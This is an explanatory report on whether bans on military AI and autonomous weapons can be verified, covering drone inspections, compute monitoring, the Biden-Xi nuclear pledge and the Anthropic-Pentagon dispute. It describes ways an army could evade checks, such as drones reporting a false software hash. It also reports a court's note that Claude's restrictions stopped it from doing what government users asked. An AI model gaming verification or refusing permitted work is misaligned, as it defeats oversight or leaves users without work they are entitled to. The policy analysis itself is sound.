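Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe derived a prediction for each combination of distinguishability and integration, then tested the predictions on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They divided the histories of technologies that had changed greatly over time, which produced 29 episodes in total.

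| Can outsiders tell military from civilian uses? | How widely is it used? | Prediction | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | Narrowly | Best prospects for agreement | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites |
| With difficulty | Narrowly | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Easily | Widely | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections | 16 | Warships, combat aircraft |
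| With difficulty | Widely | Worst prospects, a "dead zone" | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

The record broadly fits the predictions. States limited eight technologies that are distinctive but widely used, including laser weapons, without agreeing to any inspections. The only agreement in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

These five episodes are useful evidence, but they are too few to establish a rule about the dead zone. One of them is motor vehicles, which armies and civilians both had strong reasons to keep. Vaynman and Volpe also accept that rivalry, domestic politics and military value matter alongside technology. The best support for their theory comes from missiles and satellites, because their military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart while the main rivals stayed the same.

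### Missiles, satellites and drones

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch facilities for its missiles, so the United States wanted to inspect both the space and missile programmes. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

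By the early 1970s, rockets that carried spacecraft looked different from long-range missiles. The space rockets had become larger, still burned liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites with a lot of support equipment, while the Soviet armed forces kept most of their long-range missiles in underground silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments limited long-range missiles in the SALT agreements of the 1970s.

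Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the first SALT agreement to better satellites, which let each side watch the other. This explanation is compatible with that of the other study, which Vaynman also worked on, because analysts need both a visible difference and a picture good enough to show it. But American satellites had found the launch sites before the 1964 talks failed, so better pictures alone might not have been enough.

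Satellites that could be used as weapons became harder to identify. In the 1960s satellites were few and specialised, and American officials thought they could recognise one that carried a nuclear weapon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore banned such weapons from orbit without providing for inspections. During the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union developed more versatile satellites, as well as spacecraft that could approach and dock with a satellite to either repair or sabotage it.

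The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans replied that it was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might expose secrets about other military and civilian satellites.

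Bad relations between the superpowers can't fully explain why they agreed on missiles and not on satellites. They signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979, and the satellite talks had already stalled when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and relations worsened. Officials who wanted anti-satellite weapons may still have exaggerated how hard a ban would be to check.

Drones entered the dead zone more recently. Until 2006 almost all serious drones were military and recognisable as such. In 1987 a group of states agreed to restrict exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence in 2006 and had issued more than 1.1 million by 2019. Civilian and military models grew more alike, and by 2012 the export rules covered only 7% of drone systems. States have considered tighter limits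 but agreed on none.

Cyber weapons have a similar record. American and Russian military officials discussed a ban in 1996, and Russia later proposed disarmament treaties at the UN, which the United States opposed. In 2021 all UN members agreed on norms for cyberattacks by states, but the norms are voluntary and include no way to verify compliance.

### What the study implies for AI

AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out anything that can't by itself be a weapon or carry one, such as parts, factory methods and technologies that only improve weapons. They scored a few of these as examples, and rated computer chips and high-performance computers as both hard to distinguish and widely used. Including such technologies would have made the theory look stronger than it is, since states have never seriously tried to limit electricity or car engines, mostly because they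 had little reason to.

In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless predict "insurmountable challenges" for agreements to control AI. They expect the signs of military use to lie deep in a system's code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Governments are likely to refuse that access because similar algorithms will run in many weapons and commercial products. This forecast comes from their theory, not from the 29 episodes.

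A ban on autonomous weapons would be much narrower than a ban on military AI, but it would mainly affect drones, which are already in the dead zone. "Insurmountable" is still too strong if it means that states could never sign a ban, since they banned biological weapons without being able to check compliance. But states would probably have to accept a ban they couldn't reliably verify, and those with the most to lose if others cheated would be the least willing to accept it.

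Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states focus on what armed forces do rather than on what technology they own. Outsiders can often see the effects of an attack without inspecting the software behind it. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage is done.

### What would an inspector need to see in a drone?

Suppose an army says that none of its small armed drones can attack until an operator approves the target. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) note in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that the checks an agreement needs may depend on the weapon's military importance and on how hard it is to tell banned systems from permitted ones. By both measures, these drones would need thorough checks.

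Inspectors can see a drone's camera, processor, radio and explosive charge from outside. A drone with no radio or cable would be suspicious, because an operator couldn't approve its actions after launch. But inspectors couldn't conclude much from the presence of a radio, since an autonomous drone might also use one to send back video or receive new orders.

The inspectors would therefore have to examine the software. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states could agree on which parts to share, such as code, model weights, training data and logs. In the code, inspectors would look for the command that starts an attack and check that the drone can't run it without a new message from the operator. They would also have to rule out a hidden setting that skips this check when an enemy jams the radio.

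Some weapons openly have such a setting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, that can switch between attacks authorised by a human and attacks run by AI. An army could truthfully say it had never used the AI setting while keeping it ready for war. A ban would have to specify whether it prohibits having this ability or only using it.

Next, the inspectors would have to confirm that the drones in the army's warehouses run the code they had read. They could calculate a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code, and compare it with the hash each drone reports. But the army could program a drone to report the right hash while running different software. To detect this, inspectors would have to read the drone's memory directly or rely on a secure chip that both governments trusted.

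Inspectors checking whether the drone waits for approval could also learn from its code and weights which vehicles it recognises, which camouflage confuses it and how it responds to jamming. A rival that knew this could repaint its trucks or adjust its jammers before a war. Even if the army was telling the truth, it would have good reason to refuse inspection, as Iraq did.

How long an inspection remains valid depends on the hardware. If a drone's processor is too weak to recognise targets, the army would have to replace it, and inspectors might notice the new parts. But if the drone already finds and follows vehicles and waits only for permission to strike, removing the need for permission could take little longer than copying a file. An army could prepare the altered software in advance and install it on thousands of drones during a crisis.

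In Coe and Vaynman's terms, secret arming would very likely succeed quickly, so annual inspections would do little to deter it. Continuous monitoring would reveal even more to a rival.

Governments can struggle to decide which updates matter, even in their own weapons. American policy on autonomous weapons calls for a new review after a substantial change to a model, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that it doesn't define "substantial". Teaching a drone to recognise a new kind of tank might count as routine maintenance or as a new ability to kill. International inspectors would have the same difficulty, and the two governments involved might want opposite answers.

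### Monitoring the computers that train AI

Several methods from civilian AI safety might help, but most of them check how developers train a model or what it can do, while compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons depends on how an army uses the model.

| Method | What it could show about training | What it could show about a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Compute monitoring | That someone is carrying out a very large training run | Almost nothing about whether a drone waits for approval |
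| Model evaluations | What a submitted model can do | How a sample drone behaves in a test, but not which version the army uses |
| Incident records | Which faults developers missed | That an attack may have broken the rules |
| Tamper-evident logs | When chips ran and how much work they did | That someone approved each attack in the log |

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, explains that efforts to detect misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and escapes monitoring. Data centres that train the largest models are big, need a lot of electricity and depend on chips that few companies can make.

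*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how compute monitoring might work between the United States and China. Each government would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size. Companies and data centres would keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them. A joint body would compare these with lists of chips and ask for access if something didn't match. This would give each side warning of the other's progress without stopping either from developing AI.

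Compute monitoring would do little to check compliance with a ban on autonomous drones. A model that recognises vehicles and fits on a drone's chip takes far less computing power to train than a leading language model, so an army could train one well below the monitoring threshold. It could also retrain a civilian model. Monitoring is better suited to large models that might plan military operations or carry out cyberattacks.

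Even for large models, compute is an imperfect measure of capability, and Daley calls it a warning sign rather than a measure. Better algorithms can produce a stronger model with the same number of chips, and developers can improve some models after training by giving them more computing power to work through a problem. Governments would have to keep revising the compute threshold, and each revision could reopen the negotiations.

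Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting compute monitoring to military AI, which would avoid burdening civilian companies. They hypothesise that computing power is more closely related to risk in military systems than in AI generally, and suggest that researchers test this. Monitors would have to know which work in a data centre was military, which would be difficult if an army rented the same chips as a bank. Vaynman and Volpe describe this problem of telling military and civilian uses apart.

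*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is more optimistic about agreements on AI that depends on thousands of specialised chips. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking compliance need be no harder than the problems governments have already managed in nuclear arms control. Engineers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information. Governments would also need to build a partial system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. His argument helps little with drones that don't depend on large numbers of chips.

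### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman identifies three things that determine whether better monitoring technology helps arms control: how well states can watch each other without cooperation, whether inspectors can demonstrate control over the information they collect, and how easily states can hide what they are doing. AI could affect all three. It could find an undeclared data centre in satellite pictures, but it could also extract more secrets from a routine report or help a state conceal its work.

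Daley suggests that a monitor could infer how often a laboratory runs experiments from a series of reports on its chip use, and how reliable a country's computers are from records of breakdowns. Combined with data on electricity, hiring and imports, these reports might reveal when the laboratory expects to finish its next model. A rival government could also store the data and analyse it later with better tools.

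To see how this can prevent an agreement, suppose openness could be scored from 0 to 100. The monitor needs at least 60 to deter cheating, and the inspected state can safely allow up to 65, so they can agree on any level in that range. Better software then lets the monitor deter cheating at 50, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data. The inspected state can now safely allow only 45, which is too low for the monitor, so they can no longer agree.

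Domestic politics can make this worse. If a government limits access to protect its secrets, its rival is less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then demand more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying.

Daley compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept rather than a scientific calculation. The treaty that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

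Daley proposes monitoring that reveals as little as possible beyond whether a state is complying, and that lets the inspected state check what has been collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. Daley also warns that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects its lead in AI to bring a lasting military advantage has little reason to give its rivals warning.

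### What could rivals develop together?

Rivals can work on ways to check a ban before they agree on one. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear verification methods together. According to Daley, an international group of scientists also spent two decades developing ideas that governments later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing because the technology changes so quickly.

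Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined whether four kinds of joint work might advance dangerous abilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage. They judged research on verification and work on shared protocols less risky than building shared infrastructure or evaluating models.

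Verification is less risky because it can confirm a specific claim without uncovering anything new. For instance, two governments could develop a tool that checks whether a drone runs an approved program, without giving each other the program. The tool would still need scrutiny, because one side might build in a secret way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws. They found that methods for verifying the use of computing hardware were still at an early stage.

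Model evaluations are harder to share because they are meant to discover what a system can do. Evaluators often try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own. Tests for false or biased answers reveal less than tests of cyberattack skills. A joint test of a targeting model would be among the most sensitive, since its results would show both governments where the weapon fails.

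An evaluation also can't prove that an ability is absent. A drone that waits for approval in a thousand test flights might still attack on its own when it loses its radio link over a battlefield. Or an army might submit one version for testing and deploy another. Evaluations are therefore better for disproving claims about a weapon than for confirming them.

Incident records may be easier to agree on. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could adopt a common definition of an AI incident and decide which details to share and with whom. For a weapons ban, the most important detail would be whether a person or the software chose the target. A company can report that its model disrupted a power grid without exposing a military weakness, but an army that reports a faulty attack may be admitting that it broke the ban. Public databases of AI incidents depend on news articles, and journalists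 on a battlefield can rarely examine a drone's software.

### Checking human control instead of drones

Tamper-evident logs offer a way to check each attack rather than every weapon. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that supports a ban on autonomous weapons, suggests in its web post *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that governments might do better to verify human control than to verify that no autonomous weapons exist. The group has considered this idea since at least 2013, when Sauer's *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched* described Gubrud and Altmann's paper as containing a first sketch of technical measures for it.

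In a simple version, the drone might send its operator a picture of the target before each attack, and the operator would approve the attack with a personal digital key. The army would store the picture, the time and the approval, and give an independent body only a hash of this record, which reveals nothing about the target. If another state later alleged that the drone had acted alone, the army could show the original record to investigators, who would check that it matches the hash.

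If an army opened only its records of disputed attacks, it would reveal much less than if it let inspectors read a drone's code. These records would also remain useful after a software update, since every new attack would need its own approval. Developers of civilian AI could contribute much of the technology, because they already need reliable records of what their systems do.

However, the log can't show how carefully the operator checked each target. If one person approved forty targets in a minute, that would suggest the approvals were a formality, but a slower pace wouldn't prove that the operator had thought about each one. An army could also give the digital key to a program that approved every target, and investigators would need staff records or interviews to discover this.

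The most serious gap is that an army could leave some drones out of the system. Investigators could use the log to confirm that a person had approved every recorded attack, but they couldn't rule out unrecorded ones. If an unlogged drone killed someone, they would have to identify its owner from the wreckage. The owner could then claim that the drone had been under remote control and that the enemy had jammed the signal before it could send a record.

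## Can limits on single military uses succeed where a general ban fails?

A limit on a single military use of AI can succeed when armed forces have little interest in that use. In 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They could agree without inspectors because neither wanted a machine to decide. Few other military uses of AI are so easy to give up. Companies have also tried to rule out particular uses by contract, but when Anthropic refused to drop two such limits, the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain.

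### The promise on nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their summaries of the meeting. The promise included no inspections, and because it was voluntary, a later president could abandon it without breaking a treaty.

It also required little change. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) notes that the United States had already declared in 2022 that humans must take part in all critical decisions on using nuclear weapons, and had agreed the same with Britain and France. According to CNAS (2022), nuclear command in both the United States and China still depended on human decisions in 2022, though neither side trusted the other on the issue.

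Leaders have good reasons to keep the decision to launch for themselves. A machine that launched on a false alarm could get its own country destroyed, and a leader who had delegated the decision couldn't wait for better information or negotiate.

The formula for cooperation in a repeated game, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), shows why a promise not to automate launch needs little enforcement. If each government values mutual restraint (R) at 3, both sides automating launch (P) at 0, and automating alone (T) at 2, the right side is (2 − 3)/(2 − 0), or −0.5, so even a government that cares nothing about the future keeps the promise. This assumes that a slightly faster response doesn't make up for the risk of an accidental war, which is why T is lower than R. In the earlier example of a military rule, cheating was worth 9, so governments needed a discount factor (δ) of at least about 0.67.

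By the same reasoning, the promise changes little for now, since both governments would probably have kept humans in charge anyway. It could matter more if automation became more tempting. A leader who feared that a surprise attack would kill everyone able to order retaliation might value automatic launch at 6, and would need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep the promise. Soviet leaders had this fear in the 1980s, and their engineers built a system known in the West as Dead Hand. Soviet planners reportedly still left the last step to people. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it could pass the authority to launch to a small crew in a bunker.

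The Diplomat argued in July 2024 that the pledge had never appealed to China, because the United States was asking China to match a promise that Washington had already made unilaterally. Xi accepted the pledge four months later anyway, so a government can evidently make a promise it was going to keep without getting a concession in return.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. It called on nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that humans would control these systems and that the systems would not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. About 115 states voted in favour and more than forty abstained. Fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia.

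The American vote doesn't necessarily contradict the promise in Lima. A different president was in office, and the resolution covered the systems that inform a launch decision as well as the decision itself. A government can promise that only its president will order a launch and still refuse to discuss how its software combines radar and satellite data. Even the easiest limit becomes harder to agree on when it also covers that software.

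An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) suggested that Trump and Xi extend the promise of human control over nuclear decisions to other nuclear powers and have their officials work out how to implement and verify it. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy group, published a proposal to write human oversight of these decisions into federal law. China would notice if Congress repealed such a law, although the law wouldn't let China inspect American command systems.

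### Did civilian talks lead to the nuclear promise?

Officials from the United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and each country co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on civilian AI that year. The White House mentioned this cooperation in its account of the Lima meeting, just before it reported the two countries' promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. This is some of the better evidence that work on civilian AI can help rivals agree on a military limit.

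But experts had also been discussing military AI directly. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks among specialists on AI in national security since 2019, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. The United States had made its own nuclear promise before the government talks on AI began. The civilian cooperation may have given the presidents a convenient occasion, but the idea seems to have come from people who worked on weapons.

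### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, during the CCW's conference in Geneva. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a much broader principle, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the principle in three ways, with quite different consequences.

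| Bessent's wording | Would it stop a drone from choosing its own targets in a battle that a general ordered? |
|---|---|
| Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" | Yes, if choosing a target counts as a military decision |
| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Only if a single strike counts as major |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | No, because the general launched the operation |

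The word "major" could cover very little. A warship's automatic defences can fire without a human decision. Shooting down a missile would probably count as minor. Both governments would treat shooting down a crewed aircraft near Taiwan as a major event, but by then the machine would already have acted. The word "involved" is just as vague. It covers someone who chooses each target, someone who approved the plan a month earlier, and someone who watches a screen without time to intervene.

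A limit on a single military use, if read narrowly, would not require the Chinese or US military to give up anything. China already accepts highly autonomous weapons if a person can suspend them, and the United States does not want software to start a war.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, emphasises other matters, including trade, drug control, illegal immigration and the presidents' agreement to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xi has supported the general idea of human control. According to Moneycontrol Hindi (2026), he said at the White House in September that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control.

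Bessent's more specific wording comes from a television interview, and nothing in his account suggests that there is a signed text. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. A Chinese officer trying to learn what it required would have to choose among Bessent's three sentences, which describe it differently.

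The understanding came from the same series of summits as the two countries' agreements on AI safety. In September the presidents had agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. At the UN, by contrast, separate bodies deal with civilian and military AI.

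The order of events fits the idea that trust built in civilian safety talks carried over to military AI, but it fits ordinary summit diplomacy equally well. The presidents also agreed in Shenzhen to cut tariffs and keep their trade truce. On the same day, they and President Vladimir Putin announced agreements that covered nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Leaders who were settling several disputes at once might have agreed on military AI even if their officials had never discussed civilian safety. But the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting, so relations had not improved in every area.

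### Which other uses could states rule out?

The ban on blinding lasers shows that governments can forbid one use of a technology without banning its other uses. The table compares four candidates for a similar ban in AI by military value, clarity and ease of checking, which are three of the conditions that help a weapon ban hold.

| Forbidden use | What armed forces would lose | Clarity of the rule | Signs of a breach |
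|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides to launch nuclear weapons | Very little | Clear for the decision, unclear for the advice behind it | Probably none until a launch |
| AI starts a major military operation | Little, if "major" means a war or a large strike | Poor | Records of who gave the order, if a government released them |
| AI agents enter a rival's nuclear command network | Some intelligence and a possible wartime advantage | Fairly good | The intrusion itself, though perhaps not who sent it |
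| Autonomous weapons attack people | A lot in ground combat | Fairly good | Victims, though their wounds don't show who chose the target |

The rule against using AI to interfere with command networks looks like the second most useful, after the nuclear promise. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system interfering with a command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Both governments would be safer if neither interfered with the other's networks in this way. Spies would object, however, because software that can disable a network often starts out doing the same things as software that only listens.

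A rule against attacking people would protect many more lives, and the landmine treaty, which exempts mines set off by vehicles, is a precedent for it. But tanks have crews, so a drone that attacks only vehicles still kills people. The rule also depends on software that can recognise people in order to spare them, and an army could use the same software to attack them by making a small change to the drone's instructions.

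Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, covers acceptable uses of AI in national security and possible steps for the two countries. Negotiators who start from uses could put off the dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon, but they would still need terms that mean the same thing in both languages. The experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks wrote separate American and Chinese glossaries so that each side could see what the other meant. By October 2025 they had not agreed on a shared one, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), which adds that the Americans did not use the term "meaningful human control". American policy refers instead to "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lets commanders and officials decide what is appropriate.

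### How a company can forbid a military use

A company can set limits without waiting for governments to agree. Its usage policy lists forbidden uses, and customers accept the policy as part of their contract. If the company finds out that a customer has broken the policy, it can end the contract or sue.

Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon shows how little a company may be able to see of the way a military uses its AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three protections in the ordinary version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model: training to behave in certain ways, monitoring for harmful activity and a usage policy. American intelligence and defence agencies used a special version called Claude Gov, which scored the riskiness of their requests. Anthropic couldn't read the scores or the requests,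 and the monitoring couldn't block anything.

The policy for military users was also looser than the ordinary one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these two limits and couldn't change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon was running it.

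This makes a usage policy similar to a treaty without inspectors. It may still restrain an army whose officers and lawyers take contracts seriously, and an employee or subcontractor might report a breach. But a usage policy is weaker than a treaty in that the customer can find another supplier.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon worked with these limits for some time without objecting. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while they were discussing a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

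Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

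Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the afternoon of 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

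Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The district court in California ruled for the company on 27 August. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. It also found that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers an adversary that might sabotage a system. The court stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

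On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, passed in 2018. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. This is consistent with the California court's finding that Anthropic couldn't control a model in use, because training can lead a model to refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening.

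On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, the ruling leaves the Pentagon free to exclude Claude under the 2018 law, even though Anthropic won in California.

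### Should the company or the government decide?

The government argues that voters choose a president, not a technology company, to command the armed forces. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the practical argument that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product that a mission depends on. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

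Amodei replied that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In his view, the company was describing what its product could do safely, and the Pentagon could choose another supplier if it disagreed. He repeatedly offered to help it switch. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

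The two sides disagree less on principle than it seems. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may buy from someone else. They disagree about what the government may do to a company that refuses. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for rejecting Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

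The radio station WFMD reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted to use AI for either purpose. If that was true, the Pentagon would have given up about as little by accepting the limits as Biden and Xi did by making their nuclear promise. It objected mainly to a company setting the limits. A government may therefore reject a limit even on something it has no plans to do, if accepting it would give someone else a say in how it fights.

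Civilian safety methods also led directly to a military limit in Anthropic's case, because the company based its refusal partly on its own training and testing of Claude. That objection would lapse if a later model passed the tests, as would the campaigners' argument about danger to civilians. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would still hold, because a more accurate model would make the surveillance more intrusive.

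### What other companies allow

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break, and said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and protected human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes. Its limit on autonomous weapons applied where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, so the limit could weaken if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard too.

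Companies also change their policies on military AI. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes their demand that Google promise never to build "warfare technology". Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, then dropped the pledge in February 2025. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses a year earlier.

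A company that releases a model openly has even less control. Meta's licence for Llama forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT on the model without permission. In November 2024, Meta made an exception for American national security agencies.

Supplier limits are also poorly suited to autonomous drones, because many companies and armies can make the small vision models they need. Suppliers have more influence over surveillance and operational planning, which depend more on large language models that only a few companies can build. Even for these uses, a limit would work only if all the leading companies followed it.

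A law could bind both the Pentagon and every American supplier. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* proposes adding safeguards to the annual defence bill for 2027. This would largely answer the government's objection to Anthropic, because elected representatives would set the limits. Congress would also have to decide how much human control to require, which Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding does not specify.

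## What can confidence-building measures achieve without a ban?

Confidence-building measures can make accidents and misunderstandings between armed forces less likely, but they do not remove any weapons. The best example is a 1972 agreement that made American and Soviet warships safer around each other but never led to a limit on warships. It was based on the collision rules that merchant ships follow, so it is also one of the few cases in which a civilian safety norm clearly helped restrain armed forces.

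### How they reduce misreading

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, divides confidence-building measures into four groups: sharing information, admitting inspectors or observers, setting rules of the road for military operations, and limiting readiness and operations. A measure in the last group might keep troops away from a border, but it doesn't reduce how many troops a country has.

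Horowitz and Scharre are particularly concerned about autonomous vehicles in places where rival forces already meet, such as the South China Sea. A human captain can follow a vague order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war. No AI system could interpret such an order in 2021. Advanced models now can, but a rival can't know how they will do so. If an autonomous boat opens fire, the other side also has to guess whether the boat's government wanted it to.

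A simple distance rule can make a close approach a stronger sign of an attack, as an invented example shows. Suppose a navy meets a rival's uncrewed boats 1,010 times in a year, and ten of the boats have orders to attack. Half of the harmless boats come within 500 metres, as do all ten attackers. The navy's captains therefore face 510 close approaches, of which about 2% are attacks. The two governments then agree to keep their boats at least 500 metres away, and 95% of the harmless boats obey. The captains now face only 60 close approaches, of which about 17% are attacks.

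The captains have far fewer occasions to fire by mistake, but on each one they have more reason to fire. A distance rule therefore works better if they can also find out quickly whether a boat has strayed by accident.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely. Crews aimed guns at the other side's ships, cut across their bows and shone searchlights at their bridges. In May 1967, Soviet ships bumped the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan two days in a row. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

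The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972, at the same summit as the first SALT agreements on nuclear arms. Each navy promised to:

- obey the international rules for preventing collisions;
- keep well clear of the other navy's ships, and shadow them only from a safe distance;
- stop pretending to attack, for example by aiming guns or performing aerobatics over a ship;
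- use agreed signals, including a warning when submarines were exercising nearby;
- announce dangerous activities by radio, normally three to five days ahead;
- report collisions and other incidents through naval attachés, and meet every year to discuss them.

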